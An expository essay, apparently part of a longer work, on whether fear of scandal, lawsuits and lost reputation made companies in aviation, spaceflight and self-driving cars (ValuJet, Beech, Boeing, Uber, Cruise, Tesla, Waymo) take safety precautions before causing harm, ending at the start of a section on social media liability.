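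The new regulator also gave the public little help in judging companies, because it kept the findings of its accident investigations secret. Johnson describes how the press and politicians eventually forced it to change this policy after a Fokker airliner crashed in 1931 and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach.

### Were new airlines more dangerous?

In 1978 Congress began phasing out government control of US airlines' routes and fares. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, but many people worried that new airlines would spend less on maintenance and training so they could offer cheap tickets.

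The US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, studied airlines that had started in the early 1990s. *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program* (1996) reports that in their first years these airlines had, on average, higher rates of accidents and of less serious safety incidents than established airlines. The FAA also took action against the new airlines more often for breaking its rules.

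Earlier studies of the first airlines to start after 1978 disagreed. *New Entrants and Safety* (Kanafani and Keeler, 1989) found no significant difference in safety between new and established airlines. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) found a much higher risk of death per flight on the new jet airlines, though that result depended on a few crashes.

Serious accidents are so rare that both findings could easily be luck. Suppose new airlines are three times as dangerous as established ones, so their expected number of serious accidents over the period studied is three instead of one. There is still a 20% chance that they will have one or none. If they were only as dangerous as established airlines, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more. The General Accounting Office had more data because it counted minor events, but those counts also depend on what airlines report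 and where inspectors look.

An airline's finances may matter more for safety than its age. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. This fits the theory that a company with little future profit to lose takes less care, though an airline short of money may also be unable to afford enough care.

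ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two old DC-9 jets and soon became one of the most profitable US airlines. By 1996 it had about 50 planes. It kept costs low by buying used aircraft and paying other companies to maintain them.

There were warnings before anyone died. In June 1995 a ValuJet plane's engine broke apart during takeoff and started a fire that destroyed the plane. That summer the Defense Department inspected the airline and refused to let it carry military personnel. In February 1996 FAA staff suggested that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its operating certificate, but the agency let it keep flying while inspectors examined it more closely.

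On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators, which become very hot when they go off, without the required safety caps. Federal investigators blamed the contractor. They also blamed ValuJet for supervising it badly and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire-suppression systems in the type of cargo hold that carried the generators.

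The Defense Department, which had its own inspectors, rejected ValuJet nine months before the crash, while ordinary passengers kept buying its cheap tickets. Customers who can find out how a new company operates can discipline it before it kills anyone, but very few airline passengers can find this out.

ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA, and returned in September with fewer planes. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. AirTran flew until 2014 without a fatal crash, so the company seems to have improved. But it did so after a disaster and under close supervision, and it escaped some of the damage to its reputation by dropping its name. A young company loses less by changing its name than one that has spent decades building a brand.

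### What a crash costs an airline

Investors punish airlines for crashes that are their own fault. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, an event study of airline crashes, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that an airline's shares fell by a little over 2% when it was to blame, for example because of pilot error, but did not fall significantly when it was not. They attributed somewhat less than half of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

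A careful airline has less to fear than a careless one, but even a serious accident costs shareholders little. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that they lost about 1% of their shares' value on average, far less than the accident cost society. Liability insurance also pays most of the victims' claims, so the airline's owners don't bear the full cost at once.

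### Lawsuits over small planes

Makers of small private planes faced much heavier legal pressure. Robert Martin, in a 1991 study for the Brookings Institution, reported that their annual cost of defending and paying claims rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, gives similar figures but dates them to 1978 and 1992. Martin also found that the fatal accident rate fell more slowly between 1970 and 1989 than in the previous twenty years. It should have fallen faster if the threat of lawsuits made planes safer.

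Tarry and Truitt (1995) objected in *Rhetoric and Reality* that a young industry makes the easiest improvements first, so progress would have slowed anyway. The objection is fair. Martin's comparison rules out a large effect, but not a modest one.

The cost of lawsuits may also have depended too little on how well manufacturers designed their planes. Beech, one of the three largest manufacturers, reviewed 203 crashes over four years. Government investigators had not attributed any of them to a design or manufacturing defect, but Beech still spent an average of $530,000 on each claim. If lawsuits cost a company about as much when its design is good as when it is bad, they give it little reason to improve the design.

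Beech's history also shows that a company could win in court for decades with a design that did seem dangerous. Its popular Bonanza had a V-shaped tail. According to Tarry and Truitt, about 250 of these planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. An otherwise identical model with an ordinary tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often. Government investigators questioned the V-tail's strength in the 1950s. In a 1958 study, the company calculated that an ordinary tail would add $1,047 to the cost of each plane.

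Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast and won every lawsuit until 1985, when a jury found that the tail had caused a pilot's death. Beech fixed the structure only after that verdict and another prominent crash. Tarry and Truitt relied heavily on an article in a trial lawyers' magazine, so their account probably favours the victims. Even so, the lawsuits seem to have led Beech to make the tail safer, more than 25 years after the first warnings.

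Another manufacturer, Piper, tried to keep evidence from the courts. After one of its planes crashed in Ireland and killed four passengers, a judge found that the company had concealed, altered and destroyed documents. The judge barred Piper from contesting its liability, and the company agreed to a $10m judgment.

### Did lawsuits destroy the industry?

US manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Cessna's chief executive said unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason its production lines stayed closed.

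Tarry and Truitt thought lawsuits had made the decline worse but were not its main cause. Production had already halved between 1966 and 1970. In the late 1970s, dealers bought too many planes because they hoped to resell them at a profit during high inflation. Flight schools also ordered extra planes because veterans were rushing to use a training subsidy they expected to lose. Fuel prices then soared, interest rates approached 20% and the economy went into recession.

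Manufacturers calculated that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a new plane. They divided their total liability costs, most of which came from old planes, by the small number of new planes they sold. In Tarry and Truitt's example, a company that pays $20m for insurance and sells 200 planes reports a cost of $100,000 per plane, even if 100,000 of its older planes are still flying.

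Closing a factory does not end claims over old planes. Cessna spent almost $25m a year on lawsuits while it made no piston planes. Stopping production could prevent only claims over planes it had not yet built, so the size of its existing legal bill is weak evidence of why it stopped.

Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which Congress passed in 1994, people cannot sue the manufacturer over a crash if the plane is more than 18 years old, has fewer than 20 seats and was not on a scheduled passenger flight. A new part starts its own 18-year period. People can still sue if the manufacturer hid a danger from the FAA. The manufacturer also remains liable for harm to people outside the plane, who had no say in how old it was.

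The next year Piper came out of bankruptcy and Cessna began building a new factory. By 2001 annual sales had reached about 3,000. Rodriguez regards this as a revival, but it was only a sixth of the 1978 figure, so lawsuits over old planes can't have been the industry's only problem.

### What happened when owners could no longer sue

The cutoff at 18 years gave economists an unusually good natural experiment. Normally, manufacturers and owners both adjust when liability changes, and it is hard to separate their effects. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied planes designed long before the law changed. A plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come from how people use and maintain it.

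Economists use the term moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will pay for part of the harm. Suppose an accident costs L and the manufacturer pays a share s of it. The owner then spends money on care until

(1 − s)L × (fall in the chance of an accident from a little more care) = cost of that care

If an accident costs $1m and the manufacturer pays 60%, a $600 inspection that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves the owner only $400 on average. Once the manufacturer pays nothing, the inspection saves the owner $1,000 on average, which is more than it costs.

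In an early version of their study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) estimated the effect in two ways. The law immediately removed liability for about 70% of small planes in 1994, and their chance of an accident fell by 11.2% compared with younger planes, after allowing for age, model and other differences. For other planes, liability ended when they turned 18 in later years, and their chance of an accident fell by 11.6%. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* gives the published estimate as 13.6%.

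Owners used old planes less, which helps explain why a financial reason to be careful could matter even to pilots, who already risk their own lives. The 2008 version found that about 5% fewer of the affected planes remained in active use and that their night flying hours fell by two-thirds, though the night-flying figure rests on only two years of data after the law. Marginal Revolution attributes most of the fall in accidents to such modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions.

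There is some evidence that pilots also took more care on each flight, for example by wearing seat belts and filing flight plans. Records of these precautions exist only for planes that had accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally.

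Other companies may have contributed. Rodriguez reports that victims' lawyers began targeting maintenance shops and flight schools, and that insurance premiums for some of these businesses tripled. If the shops responded by repairing old planes more carefully, some of the improvement came from liability that had shifted to them.

The study provides little evidence on whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because it was set up to hold design constant. The law was also a weak test of that question. At 10% interest, $1m of damages payable 20 years after a sale is worth about $150,000 on the day of the sale. Ending liability after 18 years therefore relieved manufacturers of many claims over old planes but left in place most of their legal incentive to make new ones safe. This may explain why the accident rate of small aircraft kept falling after 1994, as Rodriguez found.

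Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argued that liability made flying more dangerous before 1994. They found that it reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, less safe ones. The size of this effect depends on how much lawsuits contributed to the fall in sales. If Tarry and Truitt are right about the economy and overproduction, liability is only partly to blame for the ageing planes.

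### A parachute that helped sell planes

Cirrus, a young company with no old planes to defend in court, found that safety could attract buyers. In 1999 it began delivering the SR20, a four-seat plane with a parachute large enough to lower the whole aircraft to the ground, although no rule required one. The company's motive was partly personal, because one of its founders had survived a mid-air collision. But the parachute was also easy to explain to a nervous passenger, and it helped Cirrus become the bestselling maker of this kind of plane.

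Cirrus's parachute is one of the clearest examples in aviation of a new company taking a precaution before anyone had been hurt in its product. Cirrus planes were not exceptionally safe at first, because some pilots waited too long to use the parachute or never tried. Their record improved after the company and an owners' association taught pilots to pull the handle sooner. The market rewarded Cirrus for safety equipment that buyers could see, but a less visible improvement, such as a stronger tail, would have been harder to advertise.

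### Was Boeing too valuable to take risks?

Having a lot to lose is not enough to make a company careful. Boeing was worth more than $200bn in early 2019 and had spent a century building its reputation, but its 737 MAX was still unsafe.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to keep up with Airbus, which had announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737, which would be quicker than designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per plane if its pilots needed any.

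In October 2018 the software helped cause a crash that killed 189 people in Indonesia. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing began changing the software but kept insisting the plane was safe, and the FAA let the plane keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

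Before the first crash, Boeing may have believed that pilots would easily handle a failure. The five months between the crashes are harder to excuse. Boeing knew about the danger and had an enormous amount to lose, but grounding the plane would have been expensive and might have helped Airbus. The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20bn.

### Certificates and consent forms

The rules for new kinds of aircraft now vary widely depending on whom they carry. The strictest apply to air taxis, which are small electric aircraft that take off vertically. As with other passenger aircraft, the FAA normally has to approve the design and then certify that each aircraft matches it before a company can sell tickets.

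These rules prevent companies from putting passengers at risk when they are short of money. The German developers Lilium and Volocopter both filed for insolvency in late 2024, before carrying any paying passengers. Such companies could not have paid much in damages. But certification, like drug approval, makes it hard to tell how careful they would be without it.

Companies took some precautions by choice. In February 2022, a propeller blade broke off a prototype made by the US company Joby. Pilots were controlling the aircraft from the ground over an uninhabited area, and nobody was hurt.

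Companies may soon have more freedom to decide when to fly. In October 2023 China certified EHang's pilotless air taxi, before the United States had certified any air taxi. In September 2025 the US government announced a trial programme that would let companies begin some operations before full certification, with flights planned for 2026.

Delivery drones carry no passengers, so they mainly endanger strangers on the ground. In January 2025 Amazon paused drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona for about two months to change the software. Two drones had crashed at a test site the month before, and Amazon had found that dust could disrupt the altitude sensor. Amazon showed this restraint before anyone had been injured. It needed the FAA's approval for the changes, but it also had a much larger business whose reputation an accident could have damaged.

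Passengers on private spacecraft get the least protection from regulation. A 2004 law, which Congress has extended until 2028, generally stops the FAA from setting safety rules for the people on board. The agency can restrict a design or practice only after it has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Companies must instead tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe, and passengers must sign to accept this. Several states, including Florida and Texas, also protect companies from many lawsuits by passengers they have warned.

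Supporters of informed consent argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, and that early rules could lock in poor designs. But passengers can hardly judge a rocket's safety better than ValuJet's customers could judge the airline's maintenance. NASA can judge much better, and it set demanding safety requirements for SpaceX's Dragon capsule before letting its astronauts fly in it. Private passengers on the same type of capsule benefit from those checks.

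Blue Origin took considerable care with its New Shepard rocket even without such a customer. It flew the rocket 15 times with nobody on board before its founder, Jeff Bezos, joined the first crew in July 2021. The capsule also had an escape system, which worked when a booster failed on a flight without passengers in 2022. Bezos had strong personal reasons to want a safe rocket, and he could afford to take the time to build one.

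Virgin Galactic's spaceplane needed pilots even for tests. In 2014 a co-pilot unlocked part of the tail too early, and the plane broke up, killing him. Investigators found that the plane's builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected against this single mistake. Virgin Galactic then added a device to prevent it.

People on the ground never signed a consent form, and the law treats them differently. Before licensing a launch, the FAA checks that the expected number of public casualties is no more than one per 10,000 launches. The company must also have insurance, or enough money of its own, to cover third-party claims up to an amount the agency sets.

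## Did self-driving car companies hold back before their cars hurt people?

Aircraft makers need the FAA's approval before they can sell a new airliner, but no US agency approves new cars. Carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and when companies began testing self-driving cars, none of those standards covered how well software drives. Some states required permits, while others required almost nothing. Self-driving car companies therefore had more freedom than drug or aircraft makers, which makes their early behaviour a better test of market discipline.

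### Companies that stopped early

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. By 2012 it had a system that could drive on highways with a person supervising, and it lent cars to employees for their commutes. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were filming them. One searched the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at 65 mph. Others put on make-up, and one fell asleep. Google abandoned the feature and decided to work only on cars that would never need a person to take over.

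Nobody had been hurt using the feature, and no regulator had told Google to stop. Google's motive is less clear. In 2017, John Krafcik, who ran Google's successor company Waymo, publicly presented the decision as a matter of safety, not lawsuits, and called what the cameras had shown "pretty scary". But by then Waymo had a commercial reason to contrast itself with Tesla. Google also gave up little, since it had no customers waiting for the feature and hoped to earn far more from driverless taxis.

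General Motors held back even though it risked losing ground to a competitor. In 2014 it announced Super Cruise, a system for hands-free highway driving. In January 2016, three months after Tesla released a competing system, Autopilot, GM postponed the launch to 2017, saying it wanted to get the technology right. When Super Cruise went on sale, it used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and it worked only on divided highways that GM had mapped, though no US rule required either precaution.

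GM also had good reason to fear another scandal. In 2014 it admitted that some employees had known for years about a faulty ignition switch that could disable airbags. A compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, and GM paid $900m to settle a criminal case. Super Cruise is probably the best example of restraint before harm in this industry, though the product may simply have been unfinished. If fear did influence GM, much of it came from harm it had already caused with a different product.

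In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars drove itself. Such a promise could make a company more careful, because it gives up the easiest defence, blaming the driver. But the company risks no money until it sells such a car. Volvo had planned to lend self-driving cars to 100 customers in Gothenburg by 2017. It began instead with cars that families had to supervise, and over the next ten years it sold no car that the promise covered. Fear of liability may have contributed to the delay, but the technology also turned out to be much harder than almost every company had expected.

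The start-up Comma.ai stopped faster. In September 2016 its founder, George Hotz, announced a $999 device that would let some ordinary cars steer and brake themselves on highways. The next month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, asked him how he knew it was safe and threatened fines of up to $21,000 a day if he didn't answer. Hotz cancelled the device, writing that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

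About a month later, Comma.ai published the software for anyone to use, along with plans for building the hardware. It later sold hardware on which customers could install the software themselves. Comma.ai had cancelled the product before it hurt anyone, but it did so because of a regulator, not the market. The software still reached the road, and the cancellation mainly moved responsibility from the company to its customers.

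### What investors could see

Investors can reward a company for holding back only if they can tell caution from slow progress. Starsky Robotics developed trucks that drove themselves on highways and that people drove remotely the rest of the way. In 2019 it drove a truck on a Florida highway with nobody on board. It had spent most of the previous two years on safety engineering, which meant working out how the system could fail and showing that it would handle those failures.

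When Starsky closed in 2020, Seltz-Axmacher wrote that investors had shown little interest in this work and preferred companies that kept adding features. An investor on a short ride may be impressed when a truck changes lanes by itself, but can't tell whether it will make a dangerous mistake every thousand miles or every million.

Seltz-Axmacher had an obvious reason to blame investors for his company's failure, and he also blamed slow progress in AI and the poor economics of trucking. But his account fits Shapiro's theory that reputation does little to protect quality that buyers can't observe. A start-up that needs new funding every year or two may run out of money before it benefits from its caution.

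### Uber removed two safeguards before its fatal crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates crashes but can't make rules.

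The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her path with each switch. It did not recognise her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It identified a danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting, so that it wouldn't brake for false alarms. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

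The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but Uber had disabled them. Uber officials said the brakes were incompatible with the company's self-driving system at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its brakes would have prevented 17 of them.

Uber relied on a human operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator in Tempe was watching a video on her phone. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while GM's subsidiary Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

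Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, also warned executives by email that the cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators were poorly trained. The email became public nine months later.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death. It spent $457m on self-driving cars and other new technology in 2018, so even a $10m settlement would have added about 2% to that budget. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

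The scandal hurt Uber more than the lawsuit did. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing there, and it kept its self-driving cars off all public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking system switched on. It had also rewritten its software, and it told investigators that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests soon after the crash, so the scandal made at least two other companies more cautious before their cars had hurt anyone.

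### Cruise worried about the wrong part of its reputation

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, and its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over instead of stopping where it was, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials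 in three meetings from seeing the video clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the taxi hit the woman.

The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news reports that their taxi, not the human driver, had caused the accident, and kept repeating this correction after they learned about the dragging. The leaders clearly feared a scandal, but that fear made them less honest in the hours after the crash.

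Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence NHTSA's investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. Cruise then stopped all driving nationwide and recalled its software to fix how its cars responded after a collision. The chief executive and eleven others left. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis, after spending more than $10bn on them. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

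Losing its permits and the trust of officials did far more damage to Cruise than its legal costs did. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8m and $12m, and three government penalties came to about $2.1m.

There is little sign that the prospect of such losses had slowed Cruise down. In August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet, but only because the DMV asked it to. Quinn Emanuel's report shows that Cruise was not ready to deal openly with a serious accident, but it can't settle whether Cruise had expanded too fast, because the firm did not assess whether the taxis were safe.

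### Tesla's six years from crash to verdict

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when he hit a truck while using Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board then advised six carmakers to prevent such systems from working on roads they weren't designed for, and to monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

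On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Neither was a Tesla customer, and market pressure protects third parties like them least.

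Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, but the company let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the country road where McGee crashed. The car's maps could identify the type of road, and Tesla already prevented drivers from using Autopilot with a door open or a seat belt unfastened, so it could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads too. Tesla had also recorded that Autopilot locked McGee out 23 times for ignoring its warnings in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and then set off again with Autopilot on.

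Some evidence in the case favored Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed limit, and he admitted it was his job to watch the road. The victims' experts accepted that he might have crashed even without Autopilot. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

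On 30 May 2025 the victims' lawyers offered to settle for $60m, but Tesla refused (Scarcella, 2025, *Tesla rejected $60 million settlement before losing $243 million Autopilot verdict*). In August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67%. It set the victims' losses at $129m, of which Tesla owed about $43m, and added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone. If Tesla had expected to lose either $243m or nothing, refusing would have made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%.

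The verdict came more than six years after the crash. Tesla had changed Autopilot in the meantime, but mostly because of regulators:

| What Tesla changed | Years after the crash | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Began using a camera in newer cars to check drivers' attention | 2 | Unclear; publicity over another fatal crash had just increased |
| Recalled about 2 million US cars to strengthen warnings and suspend inattentive drivers from Autopilot | Nearly 5 | NHTSA's findings |
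| Stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market cars in California | Nearly 7 | The state threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars |

The victims had sued about a month before Tesla began using the camera, so the lawsuit may have contributed to that change. An expert for the victims thought the recall's new suspension rule would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would have lost access to Autopilot that day. But even after the recall, Tesla did not follow the NTSB's recommendation, made before the crash, to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Regulators prompted the clearest improvements, as in Graham's studies of ordinary cars.

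### Will the verdict make carmakers more careful?

Tesla was worth nearly $1 trillion on the day of the verdict, so $243m was about 0.024% of its value. Its shares fell 1.8%, but the market fell 1.6%, and Tesla's shares usually move more than the market. Investors apparently did not expect the verdict to change much.

The $243m comes to about $120 for each of the 2 million cars in the recall. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. If each had cost Tesla $243m, the total would have been nearly $3.2bn, or about $1,600 a car. Damages that large would give any carmaker a strong reason to limit where its system works. The verdict's deterrent effect depends largely on how much other victims can expect to win.

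In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a driver who died in 2023 when his car hit a fire engine, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The amount is confidential. The settlement can still deter Tesla, which knows what it paid, but other carmakers and Tesla's customers learn much less from it than they would from a trial.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least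 limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the victims' losses. That limit would reduce the total to about $170m, still almost three times the settlement Tesla refused.

In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict will make cars less safe. They say the jury punished Tesla for including one safety technology without adding three more: limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They argue that companies will add no safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits over those they left out.

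The argument is reasonable for the braking system, which might have braked for hazards that weren't there and caused other crashes. It is weaker for the other two, because GM had been selling both with Super Cruise since 2017. Tesla replied that Super Cruise and similar systems needed more safeguards because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The brief also treats Autopilot as a safety technology, but in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported little evidence that such systems prevent crashes, although automatic emergency braking does.

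GM's restraint may therefore have put legal pressure on Tesla, because once one company takes a precaution, its rivals find it harder to claim that nobody could have done better. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages partly because other manufacturers had shown that they could avoid the danger. A few months earlier, a Florida appeal court had refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash because it considered Tesla's technology state of the art. If courts disagree about whether rivals' precautions matter, carmakers can't easily predict how much carelessness will cost them.

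### Waymo's slower route

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, more than eleven years after Google started the project. Waymo did not carry ordinary passengers on freeways without a human driver until November 2025, a decade after Tesla's customers began using Autopilot there.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo's own researchers calculated that the cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But the researchers published their methods and counted crashes regardless of fault. They also used crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021, which makes it harder for a company to leave out embarrassing cases.

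The figures don't yet cover enough miles to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. At the US average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

Waymo has also made mistakes that it should have found earlier. It recalled its software four times between early 2024 and the end of 2025, three times after its cars hit objects (a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains) and once after they illegally passed stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating the school bus problem in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations, some after Waymo had updated the software, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children got on and off buses. Waymo refused, but announced the recall in December.

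Waymo issued the recall before any of its cars had hurt a child while passing a bus. But a regulator was already investigating, and Waymo had rejected a simple precaution that would have meant losing a few hours of business a day. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

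### Why did similar companies behave so differently?

All four companies could be sued by the people they injured, and all had enough money to pay for an ordinary crash:

| Company | Value of the company or its parent | Who was meant to watch the road | State approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber in Arizona, 2018 | About $70bn | An employee | None |
| Tesla in Florida, 2019 | About $43bn | The customer | None |
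| Waymo in Arizona, 2020 | About $1 trillion | Nobody | A written declaration |
| Cruise in California, 2023 | About $45bn | Nobody | Permits |

All of these companies could pay damages, so none was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and ability to pay does not explain the differences between them. Their finances may still have mattered. Alphabet, the parent of Google and Waymo, could pay for years of testing without needing revenue from it, while GM had told investors that Cruise would earn $1bn a year by 2025, and Uber was losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

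Permits don't explain why Waymo was more careful than Uber. In late 2017 both were testing in Arizona, Waymo in Chandler and Uber in neighboring Tempe, under the same liability law and with almost no state oversight. In California, Waymo and Cruise needed the same permits. But permits did make punishment much faster. California took 22 days to stop Cruise, while the Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict.

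Uber was also far behind. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that its cars were struggling to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a human taking over, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski, who had left Google and went on to run Uber's self-driving unit, texted Uber's chief executive that they needed to win this race and should look for every shortcut. The leader in a race has more room to be careful, and participants in the AI race experiment also took more risks when behind.

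Waymo's engineering culture probably helped, since its engineers had watched their colleagues stop paying attention. Yet Levandowski had worked at Google too. In 2018 *The New Yorker* reported that he had altered a Google test car's software in 2011 so it could drive on prohibited routes. Another car spun off the road after an encounter with it, and a colleague riding with Levandowski injured his back. Google kept Levandowski on the project. Culture is also hard to judge in hindsight, because people tend to assume that a company with a good record has a good culture.

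Luck matters too. Cruise's crash began when a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of its taxi, which could have happened to Waymo. Luck is a less convincing excuse for Uber, whose test cars had driven only about 3 million miles when one killed Herzberg. At the average rate for human drivers, the chance of a death over that distance would have been about 4%.

Tesla's behaviour may depend partly on who takes the blame after a crash. When a customer is driving on Autopilot, Tesla can argue that the customer should have been watching, and the Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee. A driverless taxi has no customer at the wheel to blame. When Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its own self-driving taxis in Austin in June 2025, it used a small number of cars, put an employee in the front passenger seat and kept the cars within a limited area. Tesla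 had to be more careful partly because the taxis' software was doing a harder job, but it chose to limit where they could drive after declining for years to do the same with Autopilot.

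## Did the risk of scandal and lawsuits change social media design?

Someone hurt by a self-driving car could always sue the company that built it, but for about 25 years, people who thought a social media site had harmed them could rarely sue the site. The main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed in a post can therefore sue whoever wrote it, but usually not the site.

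Congress passed Section 230 partly because earlier law had rewarded companies for not reviewing what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court cleared CompuServe, an early online service, of defamation because it had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a New York court let a similar suit against Prodigy proceed because Prodigy screened its users' posts, which made it resemble a publisher. Section 230 protected companies whether or not they screened posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that it even protected a service that had received a complaint about a harmful post.

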